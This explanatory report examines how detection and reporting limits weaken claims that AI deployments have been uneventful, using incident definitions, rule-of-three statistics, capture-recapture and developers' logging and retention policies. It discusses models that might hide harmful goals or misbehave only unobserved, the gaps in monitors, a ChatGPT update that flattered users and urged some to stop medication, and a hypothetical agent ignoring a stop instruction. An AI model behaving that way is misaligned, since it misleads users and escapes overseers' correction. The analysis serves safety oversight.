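# Detection and reporting limits behind claims that AI deployment has been uneventful

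## What is claimed, and how a harm becomes known

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before deploying them to the public, other businesses or their own staff. Tests cover a small part of what people will later ask of a system, so experience after deployment is a second source of evidence about safety. If a system has run for months in millions of conversations without a known serious incident (an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm), developers and commentators often count that in its favour. How much it should count depends on how likely it was that someone would have noticed a harm if one had occurred, which the clean record alone cannot show.

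### Who makes the claim

GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is an early and unusually well-documented example. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released four versions over nine months, smallest first, and watched for misuse in between. In August it released a version with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and wrote that malicious use of that version could change its plan for the largest one. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI listed among its findings that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", and added a few lines later that it "cannot be aware of all threats".

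*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the accompanying technical report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), describes how the team monitored for misuse of GPT-2. They followed public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and talked to security experts. They found people discussing misuse, mostly people who understood little about the technology, but no code for carrying it out. The team thought state-backed hacking groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but those groups were also the hardest to observe, and OpenAI could not devote significant resources to them. The report acknowledges that its result "does not rule-out misuse".

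No one could reliably recognise GPT-2's output in circulation either. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Anyone could also download the model and run it on their own computer, and a downloaded copy sends the developer no data about its use (telemetry).

Seven years later the argument appears in formal risk assessments. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions (actions contrary to what its developer intends) was very low but not negligible. It added that it would be less confident if the model had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".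 In the same summary, METR mentioned low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and its impression that more might remain undetected.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that earlier Claude models lacked the skill to hide a consistent set of harmful goals across a very large volume of use. If any of them had held such goals, the company "would expect to have seen warning signs", and it saw none after deployment. It infers that its way of building models tends not to produce such goals, and that Mythos Preview, though more capable, probably lacks them too.

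The argument depends mainly on the expectation of warning signs, which is a claim about detection. Anthropic recognizes this and gives the argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview is further ahead of its predecessor than earlier releases were of theirs. It also says that if a model acted only in ways that go unnoticed for many months, a clean record "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment", though it considers this very unlikely for any model up to Opus 4.6. The news site Transformer, in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, called the argument weak and said that Anthropic admits as much, which is a little harsh, since Anthropic claims only "some evidence". By September 2026, though, Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

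Commentators argue more loosely, and often about something other than harm. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), an essay against predictions of human extinction, emphasizes that no leading model had yet invented a new AI architecture, based on the published record of who invented what. In *The AI vibe shift*, Krishnan finds the story of AI settling into something "more familiar — and manageable", a judgement about the mood of a debate. Neither is a claim about incidents, but both show how easily writers can take it as a premise that nothing dramatic has come out.

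### No harm, no detected harm, no published harm

People who say that a deployment has been uneventful may mean that no harm occurred, that nobody detected any, or that nobody made any public. Leaving false alarms aside, the first claim implies the second, and the second implies the third. The reverse does not hold, because people can miss a harm, or detect it and not make it public.

OpenAI's 2019 sentence is a careful statement about detection, because it is limited to what "we've seen". Anthropic argues from what it observed to a conclusion about what its models are like. That inference from detection to occurrence depends on the premise about warning signs. METR's phrase "without major incidents" is worded as a statement about what occurred, but an outside reviewer can presumably know only of incidents that became public or that the developer told it about.

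Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list treating missing data as absence of harm among four problems with raw incident counts. In a worked example, they searched a public database for cases in which chatbots encouraged US users towards suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two matching entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve concerned individuals. The thousands came from entries that each cover many conversations, and one of these entries drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Much of the jump must come from what companies and professional bodies chose to disclose, since it is hard to believe that chatbots became five thousand times more harmful in a year.

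### Incident, near miss and hazard

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition is broad enough to count psychological harm as harm to health and deliberate misuse as use.

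An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have led to harm but did not, as hazards. A hazard can also be a standing condition, such as a design flaw in a system that has not yet hurt anybody. The OECD's later *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions.

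The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and researchers compile mainly from press reports, draws the line elsewhere. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give its working definition: "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. An allegation is enough, and near misses are incidents. The database has an entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, for instance. Harm that has yet to occur goes into a separate class, "issues", which the editors plan to bring into line with the OECD's hazards. For a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, the two schemes work out roughly like this:

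| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| A patient follows the advice and falls ill | Incident | Incident |
| A pharmacist stops the patient in time | Hazard (near miss) | Incident |
| A patient blames the chatbot for an illness; the developer denies the link | Incident only if the link is real | Incident |
| A researcher gets the same advice in a test | Hazard | Issue |

Under any of these definitions, the public record contains many incidents. In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news stories automatically, held about 17,629 entries. That number is a poor count of harms because it includes warnings by officials and company heads, which the monitor files as hazards. The monitor also labelled as an incident a demonstration by researchers that AI tools could match voters to their ballots in the US state of Georgia, which looks more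 like a hazard under the OECD's wording. Still, the claim that AI systems have done no harm is untenable. It can be defended only in a qualified form, such as no *major* incidents or no *strong* evidence. Perset and Aranda define a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health or damage of similar gravity, but they leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious and note that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

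### From the event to the newspaper

Outsiders can count a harm only after people have noticed it, connected it to an AI system, recorded it, reported it and published the report. An invented case shows how much information can be lost during these steps.

Suppose a 61-year-old man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks a chatbot what to take for back pain and mentions his prescription. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which can raise the level of lithium in the blood until it is toxic. If a pharmacist spots the problem at the counter, the event ends as a near miss and probably nobody records it. If the man takes the tablets, he feels fine at first because the lithium builds up over a week or so. The time between exposure to a cause and the moment when anyone can observe the damage is called the latency of the harm. Other harms have no clear date. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch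 childcare benefits scandal, in which it is hard to say when the harm began or ended. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm.

His hands start to shake and he becomes muddled. His wife puts it down to a virus. He recovers when the packet runs out, and the case is lost at the noticing stage. The chatbot's developer doesn't see the harm either, because the conversation on its servers ends with the man saying thank you. The developer might still catch the bad advice if it checks. Suppose an automated monitor recognises 60 of every 100 dangerous answers it examines. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 60%. If it examines only one conversation in a hundred, it will on average find fewer than one of every 100 dangerous answers the chatbot gives. Some other harms could not be noticed by any individual. Paeth and colleagues describe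 effects spread across thousands of people, as when a recommendation system amplifies misinformation, that may be invisible in any one of them.

Suppose instead that his wife takes him to hospital. A blood test shows lithium poisoning, the doctor asks what else he has been taking, and he says ibuprofen. That explains the poisoning, so the doctor has no clinical reason to ask where he got the idea to take ibuprofen. The explanation doesn't mention an AI system, and this omission is easy to overlook because someone noticed the harm, explained it correctly and treated it.

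If the man does mention the chatbot, the doctor may or may not record it in the notes. The log, which is the stored text of the conversation, is a better record, but the man may have deleted it. Or he may have used a pharmacy chain's app, which reaches the model through an API (application programming interface, a connection by which one company's software sends requests to another's). Some business customers have a contract term called zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their inputs and outputs. Without those records, the developer cannot do a retrospective log review, which is a search of old logs for incidents that nobody noticed when they happened.

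Someone must then pass the record on. The doctor might send the medicines regulator a side-effect report that lists lithium and ibuprofen as the suspected causes. The man could complain to the developer, if it occurred to him. The law requires a report only when an event meets a reporting threshold, set by its severity or type, and a patient who goes home after two nights may well fall below it. Even a report that is received may never become public. The developer may correct the model and tell nobody, a regulator may keep its files closed, and a journalist needs a patient who is willing to talk.

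If half of all cases got through each of the five steps after the harm itself, one in thirty-two would reach the public. That share is the detection probability, the chance that an incident becomes known to whoever is counting. It differs from one observer to another. In the invented case, a hospital might know of the poisoning and a developer might know of the advice, while the public knew of neither. It varies even more with the kind of harm. A crash by a driverless car leaves wreckage and witnesses, while a drug interaction may leave only a man with a tremor. Defenders of the argument from a clean record are right that some disasters would be so visible that their absence from the news is good evidence they have not occurred, but this is not true of harms that look like ordinary bad luck.

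### Waiting for reports and looking for harm

Public health specialists distinguish passive surveillance, in which an authority waits for people to report harm, from active surveillance, in which it looks for harm in a defined population by a set procedure. Under passive surveillance, the authority learns of the man with the tremor if his doctor asks one more question and fills in a form. Under active surveillance, it might contact a thousand people who had asked a chatbot about medicines, ask what they took and what happened next, and check the answers against hospital records. Finding nobody harmed would then be informative because all thousand were asked, whereas a lack of reports under passive surveillance may only mean that harm went unreported.

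Incident reporting for AI is mostly passive, and its coverage is limited even for a passive system. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no incident reporting scheme covered the great majority of the world's AI deployments as of May 2026.

A count of incidents also needs a denominator, which is the amount of use, measured in conversations, patients, miles driven, or runs by agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). Without one, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how readily people report harm. Companies seldom publish the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues put the reach of general-purpose AI systems since late 2022 at "billions of users". If only one billion people each asked one health question a month, and one answer in a million led to an injury, there would be a thousand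 injuries a month, spread across the world's hospitals and homes, and most would have another plausible explanation.

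## Theory: what zero known incidents is worth when some go unseen

How much a clean record should count depends on the amount of use behind it and on the probability that an incident is detected. Statisticians worked out long ago how to account for the amount of use, and accounting for detection takes one more line of algebra.

### The rule of three

Suppose people use a system n times, and each use independently leads to an incident with probability r. If r is small and n is large, the number of incidents approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Its mean is nr, so the chance of no incidents is roughly e^(−nr), where e is about 2.718.

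A clean record can't show that r is zero, but it makes high values of r implausible. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which so clean a record would turn up less than one time in twenty. Setting e^(−nr) equal to 0.05 gives nr = 2.996, or near enough 3, so the 95% upper bound on r is 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the rule of three in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

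Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to surgeons' attention at a time when some were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from keyhole operations. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk per operation ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Their calculation assumes that the surgeons knew of every such injury and reported it. That assumption is reasonable for the loss of a leg, but much less so for a mild infection that began after the patient went home.

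To drop that assumption, let each incident become known with probability p, independently of the others. The number of known incidents is then also Poisson, with mean nrp. Statisticians call this thinning and use it where observers miss some of what is there. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) applies it to ecological sightings, and Sutton (2009), in *Upper limits from counting experiments with multiple pipelines*, applies it to gravitational-wave bursts, many of which are barely stronger than the detector's own noise. The chance of no known incidents is now e^(−nrp), so the 95% upper bound on r becomes 3/(np).

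If a million uses produce no known incidents and detection is perfect, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 3 per million uses. If only one incident in twenty becomes known (p = 0.05), the bound rises to 60 per million. The second figure can be checked directly. If 60 incidents had occurred, each with a 95% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all 60 escaped would be 0.95^60, or just under 5%. For a service with a billion uses a day, the bounds are 3,000 and 60,000 incidents a day.

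These are upper bounds, and the true rate may well be zero. It is also easy to misuse them to overstate risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three figures compounds the pessimism beyond the 5% that each one has, so adding up the bounds for twenty kinds of harm would give far too high a total. A single known event also raises the bound sharply, by about 70% in Sutton's version, which uses 90% confidence. A disputed case can therefore matter a good deal to an argument based on zero known incidents.

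### How far silence should change an opinion

People who cite a clean record usually want to know whether a system is harmless or hazardous. For that question, the likelihood ratio is more useful than a bound, because it compares how probable a clean record would be in each case.

Suppose a hazardous system would have produced five incidents on average over the period, and a harmless one none. Leaving false alarms aside, the harmless system is certain to have a clean record. If each incident has probability p of being recorded, the hazardous system has a clean record with probability e^(−5p), so a clean record is e^(5p) times as likely from the harmless system. The last column below shows how a clean record changes the view of someone who began by thinking the two equally likely.

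| Detection probability | Silence favours "harmless" by | Remaining chance of "hazardous" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.65 to 1 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 1.05 to 1 | 49% |

A record of zero known incidents is nearly conclusive if every incident would be detected. But if only one in a hundred would be, the record provides almost no evidence and should not make anyone noticeably more confident.

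Defenders of the clean record can fairly object that five incidents is a small number for systems with hundreds of millions of users. Enough use can make up for poor detection. If a hazardous system would have caused 1,000 incidents, about ten would have become known even at p = 0.01, so the absence of known incidents favours the harmless system by about 22,000 to 1.

This works only if each incident has an independent chance of being detected. Often, incidents go unseen for a shared reason, such as the monitor having no category for them or the harm taking ten years to appear. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody can detect incidents of this kind. A hazardous system would then have a clean record at least 10% of the time, however many people used it, so the likelihood ratio could never exceed 10 to 1.

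Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) reached a similar conclusion about software testing in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*. Most analyses assumed that testers would see every failure, which made the stated confidence too high. Ammann and colleagues found that testers who miss some failures may still be able to bound the failure rate at the very low values that critical systems need. But testers can't raise their confidence in that bound as far as they like without very strong assumptions about how they detect errors, which the researchers thought real projects were unlikely to meet.

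Anthropic's argument about Claude Mythos Preview relies on an expectation of warning signs, which amounts to a claim that earlier models with harmful goals would have produced many visible incidents. Heavy use of those models supports this claim for misbehaviour that someone could have noticed, but it would not reveal a model that misbehaved only where nobody could see. The argument can therefore be no stronger than Anthropic's judgement that such a model is very unlikely.

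### When nobody knows the detection probability

The calculations so far took p as given. A count of known incidents depends only on the product rp, so it can't be used to distinguish a safe system from a badly observed one. Suppose one use in ten caused harm and only one incident in 100,000 became known. A million uses would then produce 100,000 incidents, of which one would become known on average, and the record would still be clean 37% of the time. However high r is, zero known incidents would be unsurprising if p were low enough, so a clean record puts no upper bound on r when p is unknown. Setting a bound requires only a minimum value for p, not an exact one. If there is good reason to think that p is at least 0.02, the bound is at most 3/(0.02n).

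Averaging over a probability distribution for the unknown p gives an answer that depends on the distribution chosen. For the hazardous system with five expected incidents, if every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, silence favours the harmless system by about 5 to 1. If p is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1 or between 0.1 and 1, the figure is about 1.5 to 1. Both distributions look like neutral starting points. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that different "noninformative" starting assumptions about the event rate itself can also lead to conflicting conclusions when the count is zero. It recommends openly building the available knowledge into the starting assumption, which for p means learning something about detection.

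In *Freedom from infection*, Nelli, Surendra and colleagues (2024) did this for malaria in two Indonesian districts, Magelang and Kulon Progo. The World Health Organization considers malaria eliminated after three years without a locally acquired case, provided the health system can stop the disease from returning. Nelli and colleagues collected three years of monthly records from 46 clinics and asked staff about things that affect detection, such as working microscopes and drug supplies. Of 596,264 patients with fever, the clinics had tested 66,429, about one in nine, and found 143 cases. The researchers then modelled how many people had malaria together with how likely the clinics were to find them.

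Two of the clinics reported no malaria in all three years. One tested many patients every month, and the model estimated a probability close to 1 that its area was free of malaria (fewer than one infection per 10,000 people). The other saw an average of 337 patients with fever a month but tested only one or two of them, and the model's estimates for its area varied between 0 and 150 infections per 10,000 people. The higher figure is poor evidence that so many people were infected. It is high mostly because one or two tests a month can rule out very little.

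The authorities declared Magelang free of malaria in 2014. They then spent less on prevention, clinics tested less, and a significant outbreak followed within a year. Kulon Progo received the same status in 2022 and had an outbreak of about 52 cases a few months later. Travellers may have brought the parasite back in, which the model can't distinguish from local transmission, so the outbreaks don't prove that the declarations were wrong at the time. But in Magelang the clean record led to less testing, so later months without reported cases were weaker evidence that malaria was absent than earlier ones had been.

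### Harms too large to hide

Defenders of a clean record can answer much of this well by arguing that some disasters are too visible to miss. For catastrophes, they would say, p is close to 1 and the rule of three applies unchanged.

The reply is right that p depends on severity, but the calculation can treat each kind of event separately. If no events of a given kind are known from a period, the 95% upper bound on the expected number in that period is 3/p. The detection probabilities in this table are invented, but their order is probably about right.

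| Kind of event | Chance that it becomes known as an AI incident | Upper bound on the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds die and the AI system's part is obvious | 1 | 3 |
| Hundreds die and the AI system's part is hard to trace | 0.2 | 15 |
| One person dies after dangerous medical advice | 0.02 | 150 |
| An AI agent enters a computer system without permission and does no damage | 0.001 | 3,000 |

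In the first row, detection is certain, so if nobody knows of such a disaster, none has happened. The 3 refers to the underlying hazard. One year without a disaster can't exclude, at 95% confidence, a system that would cause an average of three a year. Few people believe the hazard is that large, but their reasons come from other evidence, such as tests of what the system can do. Even with perfect detection, a short clean record is weak evidence about rare events.

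The last row matters because small events can come before large ones. Suppose there were 3,000 silent intrusions in a year and one in 10,000 such intrusions led to a disaster. The expected number of disasters would be 0.3, so the most likely outcome would be a year without one. If use then grew tenfold and nothing else changed, the expected number would be three. Someone who watched only for disasters would have missed the warning that any of the 3,000 intrusions could have given. The absence of reports of mass-casualty events is good evidence that none has occurred, but poor evidence about their precursors, which one would want to count to predict the next year.

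Astronomers have a similar problem with small asteroids. They believe they know every asteroid in the main belt above a certain brightness, but any survey misses many of the dimmer ones. *Limits on the Size and Orbit Distribution of Main Belt Comets* (2011) describes a search of 924 asteroids for comet-like tails or haze, which found no clear case. The paper corrects for the share of asteroids the survey missed at each brightness, and concludes that at most about one asteroid in 400 is an active comet, counting bodies down to 150 metres across. Another team had found one candidate among some 25,000 asteroids, a far lower rate, but those asteroids were about ten times as wide. The paper doesn't apply that rate to the smaller ones.

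The 1-in-400 limit also applies only to comets as active as those already known. The survey was designed to find comets that active and found none, but about 5% of the asteroids in it showed signs of much fainter tails. Finding out whether AI incidents follow the same pattern would take data on minor incidents, because the absence of known severe ones doesn't show how common minor ones are.

The other difficulty is attribution, which could fail in the lithium case and is the reason for the second row of the table. "We would have heard about it" is a safer claim about the deaths in a disaster than about their cause. Everyone would notice a blackout across a whole region, but if an AI agent caused it by sending a faulty command through an ordinary maintenance account, investigators may find the command and stop at the account. If someone poisons a water supply with help from a chatbot, the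 police may get a full confession that leaves out the chatbot. Still, investigators work harder on a disaster than a doctor does on one case of lithium poisoning, so it would be surprising if they missed an AI system's part every time.

### Measuring the detection probability

A clean record is weak evidence without some knowledge of p, and the most direct way to estimate p is to plant test cases. Suppose someone writes 200 conversations in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice and mixes them into the conversations a monitor examines. If the monitor flags 120 of them, its recall on those cases is 60%. If in normal use it examines only one conversation in a hundred, the detection probability for real cases is about 0.6%, and finding no incidents in a million conversations gives an upper bound of 500 per million, instead of the 3 per million that perfect detection would give.

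The rule of three also applies to the monitor. If a monitor catches all of 60 planted cases, then at 95% confidence it misses at most 3 in 60, or 5%, of cases like those. The main difficulty is that real cases may differ from the planted ones. People write test cases about dangers they have thought of and build monitors to catch the same dangers, so planted cases tend to make a monitor look better than it is. The method also covers only the part of the chain that people can safely imitate, so it can't test, for example, whether a hospital would trace a real poisoning.

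In double review, which needs no invented cases, two reviewers search the same records separately, and the overlap between their findings lets them estimate how much both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals, marking those in a first catch and seeing how many turn up in a second.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 10,000 conversations. The first finds 40 incidents, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 40, which suggests a recall of 30%. If the second reviewer's 30 incidents are 30% of the total, the total is 100. In general, if the reviewers find a and b incidents and m of them are the same, the estimated total is N = ab/m. Together the reviewers found 58 different incidents and missed an estimated 42. The second search can come much later than the first, so comparing a retrospective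 log review with what a monitor flagged at the time also gives a, b and m.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that an incident the first reviewer finds is no easier or harder for the second to find than any other. This is rarely true, because some incidents are blatant and others subtle. Suppose there are really 200 incidents, 50 blatant and 150 subtle, and each reviewer finds 80% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each will find about 55, and about 34 will be on both lists, nearly all of them blatant. The formula then gives a total of about 90, less than half the real number. This error makes deployment look safer than it is, and it grows the more alike the reviewers are. Two automated monitors built on the same language model might agree almost perfectly and miss the same incidents.

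Sutton's paper deals with this problem for gravitational waves, where several programs search the same data and tend to find the same events. It gives each pair of programs three probabilities: that only the first detects an event, that only the second does, and that both do. This handles the overlap correctly without assuming that the programs detect events independently, but someone still has to measure the three probabilities beforehand.

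Repeated reports of one event can serve in place of a second reviewer. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses them to study how readily residents report local problems. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the later ones show how fast reports come in. In a simplified AI example, a developer knows of 90 faults reported by one user each and 9 reported by two users each. If reports arrive independently and at the same average rate for every fault, those numbers imply an average of 0.2 reports per fault. About 82% of faults would then have no report, and the true total would be around 550. Publicity would make this estimate unreliable, because people who learn of a fault from the news would add reports of it.

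Capture-recapture and duplicate reports cannot estimate the detection probability p from a record with no known incidents, because there is no overlap and ab/m becomes zero divided by zero. Estimating p then requires planting cases, or measuring it on milder incidents that do turn up and arguing that it would be at least as high for serious ones.

### What engineers require before they count failure-free hours

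Engineers who certify safety-critical software have argued about the same inference for decades, under the name "proven in use". For example, a company that wants to use an existing program in a chemical plant might offer the program's years of trouble-free operation as evidence that it is safe. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has an annex on judging software from its operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and wrote a replacement that spells out the conditions for relying on that history.

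Ladkin and Littlewood's figures again follow the rule of three. To claim with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in ten million hours, a company needs 30 million hours of operation without a failure. For 99% confidence it needs 46 million. Ladkin and Littlewood say these figures apply only if failure detection was perfect, meaning that the company observed and recorded every failure, including those masked by another fault. They stress that the mathematics concerns all the failures that occurred, whether or not anyone noticed them.

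They describe a client who brings an assessor logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants it approved for critical use. That is more than twice the hours needed for 99% confidence. But the logs would look the same if they had captured only one failure in ten, and the 95% bound would then be three failures per ten million hours, which is three times the target rate.

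Requiring perfect detection is stricter than mathematically necessary, since a known detection probability p of 0.5 would only double the hours required. The requirement still makes sense because companies rarely know p, and it is easier to check that everything is recorded than to check an estimate of what was missed. Part 8 of ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has a proven-in-use route that relies on field data about incidents reported to the manufacturer, so it doesn't count failures that no driver or garage reports.

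Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that disables its normal function. The operating history usually contains no examples of this mode, so a single unusual input that switches it on can make a long clean record irrelevant. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

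Chatbots and AI agents fall well short of these conditions. Users keep changing what they ask, and developers keep replacing the model, so the hours logged on an old version may not apply to the new one. Failures are also harder to record. Engineers can check a reactor's records for a well-defined failure, such as a protection system not shutting the reactor down, but when a chatbot gives a wrong dose, the log shows a fluent answer that looks much like a right one. Somebody who knows the subject has to read it before it can be counted as a failure.

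## Developers' own monitoring: what is logged, kept and read

A developer has the fullest record of what people ask its AI system and what the system answers, so it is better placed than anyone else to check whether a deployment has been uneventful. How well it can check depends on which records it keeps, how long it keeps them, and what its software and staff look for in them.

### One conversation and one API call

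If the man on lithium asks about his back pain in Claude's consumer app, the conversation stays in his history until he deletes it, and Anthropic then removes it from its storage within 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may also keep a de-identified copy for up to five years if he lets it train models on his chats. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, or 72 hours if he has switched off the setting that saves his activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. ChatGPT's retention terms in 2025 were close to Claude's.

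Automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, also scan the conversation. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. These scans look mainly for misuse by customers, but the man broke no rule. He asked an ordinary question and got a dangerous answer. The scans could catch nearly every user who breaks the rules and still have almost no chance of detecting his case.

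Google's quality reviewers have a better chance. They read a subset of Gemini chats (Google doesn't say how large) and judge whether the responses were "low-quality, inaccurate, or harmful". A reviewer who knew about lithium and ibuprofen might spot the mistake. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the man's privacy, but presumably also prevents those reviewers from warning him.

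Suppose someone asks a question through a pharmacy chain's app, which passes it to a model through an API. By default, OpenAI logs API traffic to watch for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it. The logs may contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' results. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with similar exceptions, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Google keeps Gemini API inputs and outputs for 55 days. Its software scans for content such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and authorised employees may read what it flags, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

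If the man's wife complained three months later, none of the three companies would normally still have the exchange, but the pharmacy chain might. For instance, Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a separate set of logs that belong to the customer, who can choose whether to share them with Google.

| Service | Usual storage | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal accounts | Until deleted, plus up to 30 days | Flagged chats, 2 years; training copies, 5 years |
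| Gemini app, personal accounts | 18 months, or 72 hours with saving off | Chats read by reviewers, 3 years |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts (2025) | Until deleted, plus up to 30 days | If law or security requires it |
| Claude, business accounts | Until deleted, plus up to 30 days | Flagged chats, 2 years |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (2025) | Set by the customer's administrator | If the law requires it |
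| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content, 2 years |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | If law or safety requires it |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Not specified |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts only, up to 90 days | Not specified |

By default, Google exempts customers with a negotiated contract, called a Cloud Master Agreement, from the logging in the table's last row. Those are presumably its bigger customers, so much of the heaviest use may leave no abuse log. Some business records are kept much longer than the table suggests. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of work sessions that a business can retrieve through Anthropic's compliance service.

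A developer can store conversations without noticing what is wrong with them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI could scan ChatGPT's traffic, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to users who complained on social media. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected almost everyone and produced funny posts, and they ask what less shareable faults might be going unnoticed.

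### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer stores no prompts or responses, but classifiers still run. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results, and OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them. The developer can count what its classifiers flagged but not what they missed.

These gaps vary by region. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its API data in Japan or India, for instance, must first adopt zero data retention or a similar term that removes its content from the abuse logs. OpenAI would therefore learn less from its logs about those customers than about American ones on default terms. The companies' policies don't give the share of traffic under such terms.

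In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that data from its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, be stored for 30 days, because it had decided that zero data retention was too risky. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works, and an espionage campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless. By default no employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open it in certain cases, such as when a classifier raised a flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

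Many companies in regulated industries found these terms hard to accept. In August OpenAI said it would keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies. But in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its existing checks judged each interaction separately, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. Anthropic then announced a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Its *Covered Models* says that until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal business applications without Anthropic storing their data.

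Both schemes can leave the stored text in cloud storage that the customer controls, where the developer's software examines it. When OpenAI's software finds a problem, the company learns the type of activity and its severity but can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it. Anthropic sends its flags straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do next. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, no Anthropic employee needs to review the flags.

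This arrangement is better for detection than judging each request alone and discarding it, but it divides the knowledge between the customer and the developer. If an AI agent at a bank keeps working after someone tells it to stop, the bank can read what happened but can't see whether the same thing is happening at other banks. The developer may see similar alerts from ten banks without being able to read any of the conversations. The bank also has obvious reasons not to publicise the incident.

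Automated review is increasing for the most capable models. On Google Cloud, Google logs every prompt and response for Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption, whereas for most of its own models it logs only suspicious prompts. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers while it investigates or prevents severe risks, and to have people read content that its classifiers flag.

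### Models that run on other people's machines

None of these arrangements applies to an open-weight model that someone runs at home. The developer publishes the weights, a file of numbers, for download, and the user's own computer does all the calculations, so the prompt and the answer never pass through the developer's servers. The developer would receive telemetry only if the user installed software that sent it, and the user could remove that software. This was true of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and is still true of open models today.

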